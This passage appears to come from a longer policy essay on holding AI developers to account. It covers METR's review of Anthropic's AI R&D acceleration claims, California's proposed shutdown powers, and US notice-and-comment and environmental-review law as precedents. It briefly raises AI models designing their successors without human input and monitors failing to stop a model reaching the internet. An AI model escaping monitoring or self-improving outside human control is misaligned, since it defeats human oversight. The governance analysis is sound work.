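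In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that the speed-up was already 1.97 by one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

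The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it would be hard to call false. But someone who read only that sentence would probably think the threshold was still some way off, when the private version showed that the company might already have crossed it.

METR had found problems in this part of Anthropic's reporting before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outsiders would have had no argument to correct if Anthropic had published only its conclusion.

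METR's access for the November assessment was much greater. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

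METR's access had limits. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and the company could turn down individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure of this too.

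Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But this interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger than it was.

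Readers could assess this part of the argument reasonably well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the scores of released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that adding the scores of unreleased models ruled this out. Readers still had to trust Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could test.

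Readers could see much less of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A table listed what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz inferred that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the public one. That may be right, but readers had no way to check.

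The public knew about the redactions because METR had kept the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on them. Reviewers don't always have such favourable terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

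Anthropic said that the redactions in November protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the danger the report was meant to assess. But hiding the method also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so Elster's warning about arguments that suit the speaker too well applies. Someone without a stake in that lead could judge whether each redaction was necessary. British members of parliament have asked for the unredacted report, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

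The evaluators still disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

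METR published its doubts on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models in question. If Anthropic really was moving twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in nearly eight months.

### State standards and a power to shut models down

California may soon make some of these judgements itself instead of leaving them to companies. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency, which had consulted outside experts including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the philosopher Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the main proposals. The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies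 would have to report more incidents and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The Legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt these proposals, because Newsom leaves office in January 2027. But Newsom had recently signed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that verify whether AI systems are safe, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. An evaluator such as METR currently negotiates much of its access with the company it is evaluating.

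A shutdown order would be a far heavier sanction than a $1 million penalty. If the state set the standards, a developer would have to show that its model met them, and the state would have to explain why a model that met them was safe enough. That would avoid some of the constitutional difficulty of forcing a company to state its own opinion. Californians would also have someone to vote out if the explanation was poor.

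## Notice-and-comment rulemaking

If California adopts safety standards for AI companies, its officials will normally have to propose them first, invite comments and explain their final choice. US federal agencies have worked this way since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. Courts enforce this procedure, called notice-and-comment, strictly enough that they can block a major rule because the agency failed to answer an objection. The procedure binds public agencies, but a few private companies do something similar, and stock exchanges are required to.

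### From proposal to final rule

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, reproduced by the National Archives, requires an agency that wants to make a binding rule to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must describe the proposal, or at least the issues involved, and name the law that authorises it. Anyone interested can then send in "written data, views, or arguments", usually within 30 to 60 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*.

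After considering the comments, the agency issues the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. The rule normally can't take effect for another 30 days. An agency has to go through the same steps to repeal a rule. People can also petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, so the agency doesn't fully control which subjects come up.

Those affected by a rule can challenge it in court. Judges can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but they may not replace the agency's policy with their own.

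### How a short statement became a duty to answer

The text of section 553 doesn't require agencies to respond to comments. Courts developed that duty over several decades, starting with a dispute about a utility company's shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had stopped the company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while it was being reorganised. The SEC relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the decision. The Court held that an agency's decision must be judged on the reasons the agency gave at the time, even if other grounds might have justified it.

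The SEC then imposed the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and in 1947 it won. After four years of litigation, the managers had arguably gained only a better explanation of why they had lost, but other managers could now see what the SEC's policy was.

A case about smoked fish extended the duty. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, with a single rule requiring processors to heat nearly all smoked fish to 180°F for half an hour, or to 150°F if they used more salt. Nova Scotia Food Products, which smoked whitefish, had warned that such heat would destroy some kinds of fish. A federal fisheries bureau had suggested separate rules for each species, with lower temperatures allowed when processors used nitrite and salt. The FDA already accepted this method for chub.

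In *U.S. v. Nova Scotia Food Products Corp* (1977), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held an FDA rule on cooking whitefish invalid as applied to the company. In response to comments, the FDA had said its method was the safest known, but it never said whether anyone could sell whitefish cooked that way. The judges also faulted the FDA for relying on scientific studies it hadn't shown the public, since people can't criticise evidence they haven't seen.

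Agencies must also give reasons for repealing a rule. The government had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, and expected this to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because carmakers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and drivers could detach them. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that if the belts were useless, the government should at least have considered requiring airbags. The next year it issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection, so this time the demand for reasons probably did change the outcome.

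The Supreme Court applied the same test in 2024 to a plan by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA wanted 23 states to cut pollution that drifts across their borders and forms ozone. It chose the required controls by finding the point beyond which extra spending would do little to clean the air. Commenters suggested that this point might shift if some states left the plan. In response, the EPA added a clause that the plan would continue for the remaining states. Litigation later removed 12 states, which produced more than 70% of the emissions the EPA had meant to address.

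In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend enforcement of the EPA's plan against the states and companies that had challenged it. Justice Gorsuch accepted that the EPA knew about the objection, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The majority did not consider the fuller answer that the EPA published after the hearing, because it came too late. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought that the EPA's method didn't appear to depend on the number of states. If she was right, the Court suspended a health measure over a weak objection.

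Businesses have learned to use the duty to respond to comments against their regulators. The SEC wrote a rule that would have required companies to disclose why they were buying back their own shares. A court threw it out, partly because the SEC had not responded to comments, as the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2024) noted.

Some judges think courts invented too much of this procedure. In 1978 the Supreme Court warned lower courts not to add procedures that Congress hadn't required. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that the duty to disclose technical studies has no basis in the Act's text. But the duty to reply covers only significant comments (Hart-Curran and Kranz, *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, 2026). Without that duty, an agency could collect objections and ignore the best ones.

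### Whose comments change rules

Comments do change rules, but some commenters have more influence than others. *A Bias Towards Business?*, by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), examined more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 comments on them to see whether each final rule moved in the direction commenters wanted. Rules tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, especially when businesses had sent a large share of the comments, and the study found no similar influence for anyone else. *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a later study of financial rules by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and to get the wording they wanted.

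This doesn't prove favouritism, because businesses' comments may be more useful. A business often knows better than anyone what a rule will cost and can afford lawyers to say so clearly. Either way, the result would be similar for AI, because developers and their rivals would write the most detailed comments on any proposal, while the nurse in Leeds would probably not write one.

Comments also arrive late, when an agency may already have worked on a proposal for years. Its staff may then defend the proposal instead of rethinking it, as people did in the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared the comment process to Kabuki theatre, a stylised performance of something that really happens elsewhere.

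The whole process can take years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, and one had taken nearly 14. Workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010. The comment period accounts for only a month or two of this, and Yackee and Yackee found little sign that procedural requirements had seriously slowed rulemaking at the Interior Department. Even so, if an AI safety standard took four years, developers would release several generations of models before it was finished.

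### Millions of comments, many of them fake

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 20 million comments, a total that *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) attributes largely to a bot-farm scheme. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign supporting repeal that produced 8.5 million of them, and a 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million in favour of net neutrality under invented names.

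The Commission went ahead with the repeal. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of it but sent part back because the Commission had not properly considered public safety. Santa Clara County in California, which runs emergency services, was among those that had raised the problem, and its argument had more effect in court than the millions of comments on either side.

This fits the law, under which agencies are supposed to answer arguments rather than count comments. But the number of comments still attracts attention. Marcum and Paine found that the number published on regulations.gov, the main federal site, rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. A few dockets (the files for individual proposals) account for most of the growth.

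Until September 2026, anyone could also inflate the site's comment count. Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that a person who attached a file could claim it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site would add that number to the total. When they tried this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000.

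A large number of comments can sway officials even if it doesn't sway judges. In June 2025, air regulators in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. Most items on their agenda attract fewer than ten comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a consultant with ties to the gas industry had hired CiviClick, a firm that advertised itself as an AI-powered campaign platform. When the agency's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed commenters, only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about their letters. Five replies are too few to estimate how many letters were fake. CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign.

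AI makes it harder for officials to spot a coordinated comment campaign. Staff can easily group 20,000 copies of one form letter, but a language model can write 20,000 letters that look unrelated. Large numbers of plausible objections could be harder to handle than slogans, since an agency that overlooks one good objection may lose in court. Agencies can use AI to sort comments and draft replies, but *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments.

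### Rules made without comment

An agency can skip the procedure if it finds for "good cause" that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have treated this exception mainly as an emergency power. In the 12 years to January 2025, agencies issued 1,177 major rules, the rules with the largest economic effects. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) identified 128 of these, about 11%, that agencies issued through one of two fast procedures without first proposing them. More than half of the 128 appeared in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic.

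Of the 128 rules, 116 were interim final rules, which take effect before agencies invite comments. Agencies asked for comments on all but one of these, but 64 of the 116 (55%) never led to a later final rule, where the agency would normally have answered the comments.

Since 2025 the Trump administration has used the exceptions more aggressively. In memos, the White House told agencies to find rules made unlawful by ten recent Supreme Court decisions and repeal them without public comment, although Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had justified repeals this way. In April 2025 the Department of Energy repealed a rule on how much water shower heads may release, explaining only that the president had ordered it to.

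The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, reported that 31% of final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* cites earlier GAO figures of 35% for major rules and 44% for other rules between 2003 and 2010. The three counts cover different sets of rules, so they can't establish a trend. The clearer change is in agencies' justifications, which now include the president's instructions. Such an instruction alone gives the public nothing to assess, and in December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected that explanation for a pause on wind-energy permits.

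The EPA's handling of coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, shows what can happen when officials don't have to answer objections before they act. In July 2025 the agency delayed new emission limits for the ovens, calling the deadlines infeasible. Later that year it withdrew the delay because it no longer expected significant compliance problems. In November the president exempted all the ovens for two years, saying the deadlines put their owners in an "impossible position".

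Courts often can't undo the effects in time. When environmental groups challenged a similar delay for steel plants, the EPA took comments and issued a final version while the case was pending. In July 2026 the judges dismissed the challenge to the original rule, saying they could no longer offer a meaningful remedy. An AI developer with a similar exception would be even more tempted to use it, because it can always say that a rival is about to move.

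### Private companies that take comments

Stock exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq are businesses, but the Securities Exchange Act requires them to file each proposed rule change with the SEC, together with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Congress used the same phrase for agencies. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment, then has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. It can extend that deadline to 90 days. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect as soon as the exchange files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

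The SEC can therefore overrule the exchange, but it must give good reasons. In 2017 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had approved a plan by the Options Clearing Corporation, a private company that guarantees options trades, without properly checking the company's analysis. In 2023 the same court rejected the SEC's refusal to let an exchange list a bitcoin fund, because the SEC had approved very similar products and hadn't explained why it treated this one differently. The SEC approved bitcoin funds a few months later. The 2023 case illustrates Schauer's point about reasons, because the SEC's reasons for its earlier approvals made the refusal hard to defend.

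Exchanges accept this control because they can't operate without registering with the SEC, and the law gives them power to discipline their members. A legislature could similarly allow AI developers to train frontier models only if they file changes to their safety thresholds with a regulator. It would also have to set the standards for reviewing those changes. The SEC compares each proposal with the standards in a statute, but no comparable American statute sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk.

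Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board of outside experts to review its decisions to remove or keep particular posts. The board began hearing cases in 2020 and invites public comments on them. It can overrule Meta about a post or an account, but it can only make recommendations about policy, to which Meta must respond publicly within 60 days.

The board's best-known case, Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in January 2021, drew 9,666 comments. The board upheld the suspension but told Facebook that it couldn't leave the penalty indefinite, and Facebook set a term of two years. Facebook also agreed to carry out 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. But it declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions and answered two only in part.

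Meta can change its policies without going through its Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily and outside its usual procedure, but had no power to reverse the changes. Because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, only the law could overrule him.

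OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec is looser still. The document sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, for example when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI invited comments on the first draft in May 2024. In August 2025 it reported on a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with the document, and described which of the resulting proposals it would adopt. That is more than most companies do, and a survey can reach people who would never write a comment. But OpenAI chose the questions and judged the answers, and nobody could have overruled it if it had ignored them all. The Model Spec also concerns how models behave, so even a perfect consultation on it would not settle whether OpenAI should train or release the next model.

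The six questions about any mechanism for giving reasons bring out how much these arrangements differ:

| | Federal agency | Stock exchange | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The law, unless the agency claims an exception | The law, for every rule change | A user's appeal or a referral from Meta | OpenAI's own choice |
| Who must speak? | The agency, in writing | The exchange, then the SEC | Meta, though it can refuse questions | Nobody |
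| Before or after? | Usually before | Before, except for fees and some other changes | Usually after | Often between versions |
| Must anyone answer objections? | Yes, if they are significant | The exchange must satisfy the SEC, which must explain its decision | Meta must respond to recommendations | No |
| Who judges? | Courts | The SEC, then courts | Outside experts, paid from a trust that Meta funds | OpenAI |
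| What follows from a bad answer? | A court can strike down the rule | The SEC can block the change | The board can reverse a decision on a post, but not a policy | Criticism |

None of these procedures reliably makes the decision-maker face the public in person. Even a federal agency answers through a long document that staff and lawyers drafted, and a commenter who finds the answer evasive can't follow up without going to court.

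### Safety thresholds and single releases

Notice-and-comment suits decisions that work like rules. A safety threshold applies to many future models, so people can discuss it before anyone knows which model will cross it. At that stage, a developer has less money at stake in where the threshold is set.

Suppose Anthropic wanted to raise its threshold for dramatic acceleration from a factor of 2 to 3. Under a procedure like section 553, it would publish the proposal and the evidence behind it. METR might ask why the pace before October 2025 is the right baseline, and a critic might ask whether Anthropic was raising the threshold because it was about to reach it. Anthropic would have to answer both before the change took effect. Merely saying that it had considered the point, as the EPA did in the ozone case, wouldn't be enough.

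A federal agency normally publishes its final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect, but California's SB 53 lets a developer publish its justification for changing its safety framework up to 30 days after the change. By then, the developer may already have trained a model under a looser standard.

Section 553 lets an agency relieve a restriction without the 30-day wait, because the wait mainly protects businesses that need time to comply. A safety threshold protects people outside the company, so a sensible version for AI would let a developer tighten a safeguard immediately but require it to wait before loosening one. It would also need an exception for emergencies. Agencies left more than half of the interim rules that GAO studied unfinalised, so any emergency change should lapse after a few months unless the developer has answered the comments on it.

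A company could run such a procedure voluntarily, but then it would judge its own answers, as OpenAI does with the Model Spec. The procedure would have force only if a legislature let a regulator or court block a change that the company had failed to justify.

The procedure is poorly suited to single decisions. American agencies use notice-and-comment to make rules, but they usually decide on individual licences under different procedures. A decision to release a model depends on test results that may be only days or weeks old, and few outsiders could say anything useful about them without access to the model. A 30-to-60-day comment period would also last about as long as the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. Anthropic might accept that once, for an unusually dangerous model, but it could hardly wait that long before each training run, internal deployment and release.

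The rule from *Chenery* is easier to apply to AI developers, because that case concerned a single decision. A developer could record its reasons on the day it approves a model for internal use, and later reviewers would judge the decision by those reasons. If the developer had relied on monitors to stop the model from reaching the internet and the monitors failed, it couldn't then defend the decision by saying the benefits had always been worth the risk.

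## Environmental impact statements

Congress created a separate procedure for single projects, such as a dam, a railway or a ski resort. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves one, it may have to publish an environmental impact statement, in which it forecasts the damage and compares the project with alternatives. A developer deciding whether to start a training run is more like someone planning a dam than like an agency writing a general rule, because it faces one large decision whose consequences may be hard to undo.

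### From proposal to decision

The U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, or NEPA, requires a federal agency to write an impact statement when it proposes a "major Federal action" with a reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the human environment. Agencies exempt many kinds of routine action, and they write a shorter environmental assessment when the effects are unknown or unlikely to be significant. Full statements are rare. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *National Environmental Policy Act*, which is critical of the law, counts only 841 full statements among 192,707 reviews of projects under the 2009 economic stimulus.

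An agency that needs a full statement first asks, in a published notice, which alternatives and effects it should study, a stage called scoping. Under regulations that applied to every agency from the late 1970s until 2025, it then published a draft, took comments and answered them in a final statement. Finally, it issued a record of decision, in which it named the alternative that would do the least environmental harm and, if it had rejected any practicable way of reducing the harm, explained why.

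The agency must compare its proposal with "a reasonable range of alternatives", including doing nothing, and must analyse any environmental harm that doing nothing would cause. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to describe what would probably happen if it held back, not simply assert that a rival would build the model anyway. It would also have to compare that outcome with training the model now, later or on a smaller scale.

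NEPA binds only federal agencies, but it affects private companies that need federal permits. In 1978 a company called Methow Recreation applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in a national forest in Washington State. The US Forest Service therefore had to write an impact statement, which compared five options, from no resort at all to one for 10,500 skiers. State officials warned that development could kill or drive away more than half of the state's largest migratory deer herd. The Forest Service estimated 15%. It reported both figures and approved a resort for 8,200 skiers.

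Opponents sued, and in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Forest Service in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*. Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort under NEPA even if it expected to lose the entire herd. The Act prohibits only "uninformed - rather than unwise - agency action". If NEPA covered AI, an agency could publish a forecast that a training run had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and then permit the run. It would still have to explain its decision under ordinary administrative law, but NEPA wouldn't require it to give the risk any particular weight.

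Stevens nevertheless thought the procedure was "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision". The procedure also warns other people. Most of the expected air pollution at Sandy Butte would come from wood fires on private land, which the Forest Service didn't control, and the statement gave the county time to restrict wood stoves. Similarly, if a developer forecast that its next model could break into common hospital software, hospitals could start fixing that software before the model existed.

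### Changes since 2023

In 2023 Congress limited impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices. It also set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend, and told agencies to let a project's sponsor write the statement under agency supervision. Since July 2025, a sponsor who pays 125% of the statement's expected cost has been entitled to have it completed within one year.

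Courts were the main enforcers of NEPA until the U.S. Supreme Court limited their role in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approves railways had collected more than 1,900 comments and written an impact statement of over 3,600 pages. A lower court still cancelled the board's approval because the board hadn't fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

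The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even when those effects are foreseeable. A court need not cancel an approval because of a flawed statement unless the agency might have decided differently after writing a better one. The majority complained that opponents had used NEPA to delay projects, including wind and solar farms, that complied with every other environmental law. In *NEPA Declawed*, Zeeh (2026) sees the opinion as a deliberate weakening of environmental review.

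If the reasoning in the ruling on separate projects were applied to AI, a statement about publishing a model's weights might leave out what other people would later do with them, which may be the main danger.

The regulations common to all agencies are gone too. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued them in 1978 under an order from President Carter. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the council then withdrew the regulations. It confirmed the withdrawal in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It had received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. Agencies now follow their own procedures. NEPA itself requires them to invite comments at the scoping stage and publish the final statement, but it doesn't require a public draft or a record of decision. People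 may therefore lose the chance to criticise a forecast while the agency can still correct it.

None of this currently applies to training a model, because training one requires no federal permit. If a developer built a data centre on federal land, the statement would cover its water use and gas turbines, but probably not the models it trained there. The Supreme Court has also read "environment" narrowly. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), neighbours of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant wanted regulators to consider the distress that restarting a reactor would cause. The Court held that NEPA didn't cover distress caused by the risk of an accident, because a risk is not a change in the physical environment. Nozick thought a society had good reason to prevent this kind of fear.

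### California and the European Union

The California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 requires more. If a project would do significant harm, the agency must adopt any feasible alternative or safeguard that would substantially reduce it. If significant harm remains, the agency can approve the project only after explaining in writing, with substantial evidence, why specific benefits outweigh that harm. Californian lawyers call this justification a statement of overriding considerations.

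An agency can't cite a project's benefits to justify harm that it could feasibly prevent. California State University planned to expand a campus on a former army base to 25,000 students, which would strain local roads and fire services. The university refused to pay its share of the improvements because it believed it had no legal power to do so, and declared that the benefits of the campus outweighed the harm. In *City of Marina v. Board of Trustees* (2006), the California Supreme Court rejected this justification because the university did have the power to pay. By the same logic, a developer couldn't cite future cures for cancer as a reason to accept a risk that six more weeks of security work would remove.

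The Act has covered private projects since 1972, when the same court applied it to a developer who needed a county permit for condominiums and shops at Mammoth Lakes. It has a bad reputation among people who want to build homes, because opponents can sue over almost any defect in a report. In June 2025 Governor Newsom signed laws exempting most new housing in built-up areas.

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment applies to both public and private projects, and divides the work between the developer and a public authority. A company that wants to build a refinery, for example, writes the report, using competent experts. It must describe the reasonable alternatives it studied and give the main reasons for its choice. The public then has at least 30 days to comment. A public authority with enough expertise to check the report reaches a "reasoned conclusion" about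 the project's significant effects. If it approves the project, it must publish its main reasons and explain how it took the comments into account.

This arrangement suits AI because the company knows the most about its model but shouldn't judge its own case. The EU's code of practice for AI already has companies submit their arguments to the AI Office, but it doesn't provide for public comment or a published conclusion.

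### Length, delay and accuracy

The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that recent final American impact statements, written before the new limits, averaged 661 pages, and that agencies took four and a half years on average to complete the process. By 2024 the median time had fallen to a little over two years.

These averages describe only the largest reviews. Forrest Fleischman and colleagues (2020) examined 33,976 Forest Service decisions and found that 1.9% had required a full statement. The median review of any kind took 131 days. However, a project's opponents can delay it for years by suing, even if they lose. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, found in *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) that agencies won about 80% of the appeals it studied, but that an average of 4.2 years passed between the agency's review or permit and the end of the case.

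A more basic worry is whether the forecasts are accurate. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher, compared 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements with what had happened. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were close to the outcome without some qualification. Many were so vague that almost any result would have fitted them.

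Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian environmental impact assessments found that predictions precise enough to test were 44% accurate on average. They were least accurate where the damage was more severe than expected. The audit is old, and forecasting has since improved, but the assessments covered dams, mines and roads, which engineers understood far better than anyone understands the next frontier model. Unless required to make testable forecasts, an AI developer would probably write vague ones too.

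The effect of statements on projects is harder to measure, because an agency may drop a bad idea before it publishes anything. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, the political scientist Serge Taylor found that NEPA had the most influence when environmental specialists inside an agency had allies outside it who could sue. Stephen Jay and colleagues (2007) later reviewed research from many countries and concluded that assessments had only a limited influence on decisions.

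Environmental impact statements have had some striking successes. James Watkins, President George H. W. Bush's energy secretary, told Congress in 1992 "Thank God for NEPA", because the review had kept him from hurrying into the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons. In the late 1990s, people outside Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, pointed out that its experts had left wildfire out of a draft statement. The Department of Energy added an analysis, and the laboratory cleared trees around some hazardous buildings before a wildfire burned through thousands of acres of the site in May 2000.

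### The worst-case rule

Wildfires are common in New Mexico, so the experts could estimate the danger. Writing about a disaster that has never happened is much harder. Under the 1978 regulations, an agency that lacked important information and couldn't reasonably get it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo.

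Agencies complained that the rule made them spend time and money on imaginary disasters. In 1986 the council replaced it with a duty to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm by generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis rested on credible evidence rather than conjecture. In *Robertson*, the Supreme Court confirmed that they no longer had to analyse the worst case. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that the tanker Exxon Valdez had run aground in Alaska about five weeks before the decision, spilling more than ten million gallons of oil.

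The 1986 rule was better for dangers that scientists know how to study, because it directed attention to evidence. But it would require too little of frontier AI developers. Few methods for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe are generally accepted, so a company could truthfully say that and write little else. The older rule would have made the company describe the catastrophe and take a position on its likelihood. However, that rule gave no clear stopping point, and for AI the worst case is always human extinction. A sensible rule would require developers to describe the worst outcome that could credibly follow from the decision, and to set out all the steps leading to it so that critics can challenge them.

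An agency may also be unable to calculate the odds because they depend on what an enemy chooses to do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission once refused to consider a terrorist attack on a store of spent fuel in California, partly because it couldn't put a number on the risk. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that this reason was inadequate, although another court later disagreed. A developer would face the same problem in estimating how likely a foreign government is to steal its model's weights.

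The 1986 rule disappeared with the other common regulations, so there is no longer one federal standard for describing an improbable catastrophe.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for using NEPA against a risk to everyone is a lawsuit about a physics experiment. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They claimed it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. American agencies had helped pay for the collider, so the two men argued that those agencies first had to write an impact statement.

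In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. It found no "major Federal action" because the United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and had no vote on the council of CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider. Earlier courts had found 10% too little to make a project federal. The judge added that Congress did not pass NEPA to let scientists continue their disagreements in court. The ruling came 16 days after CERN sent the first beams around the ring.

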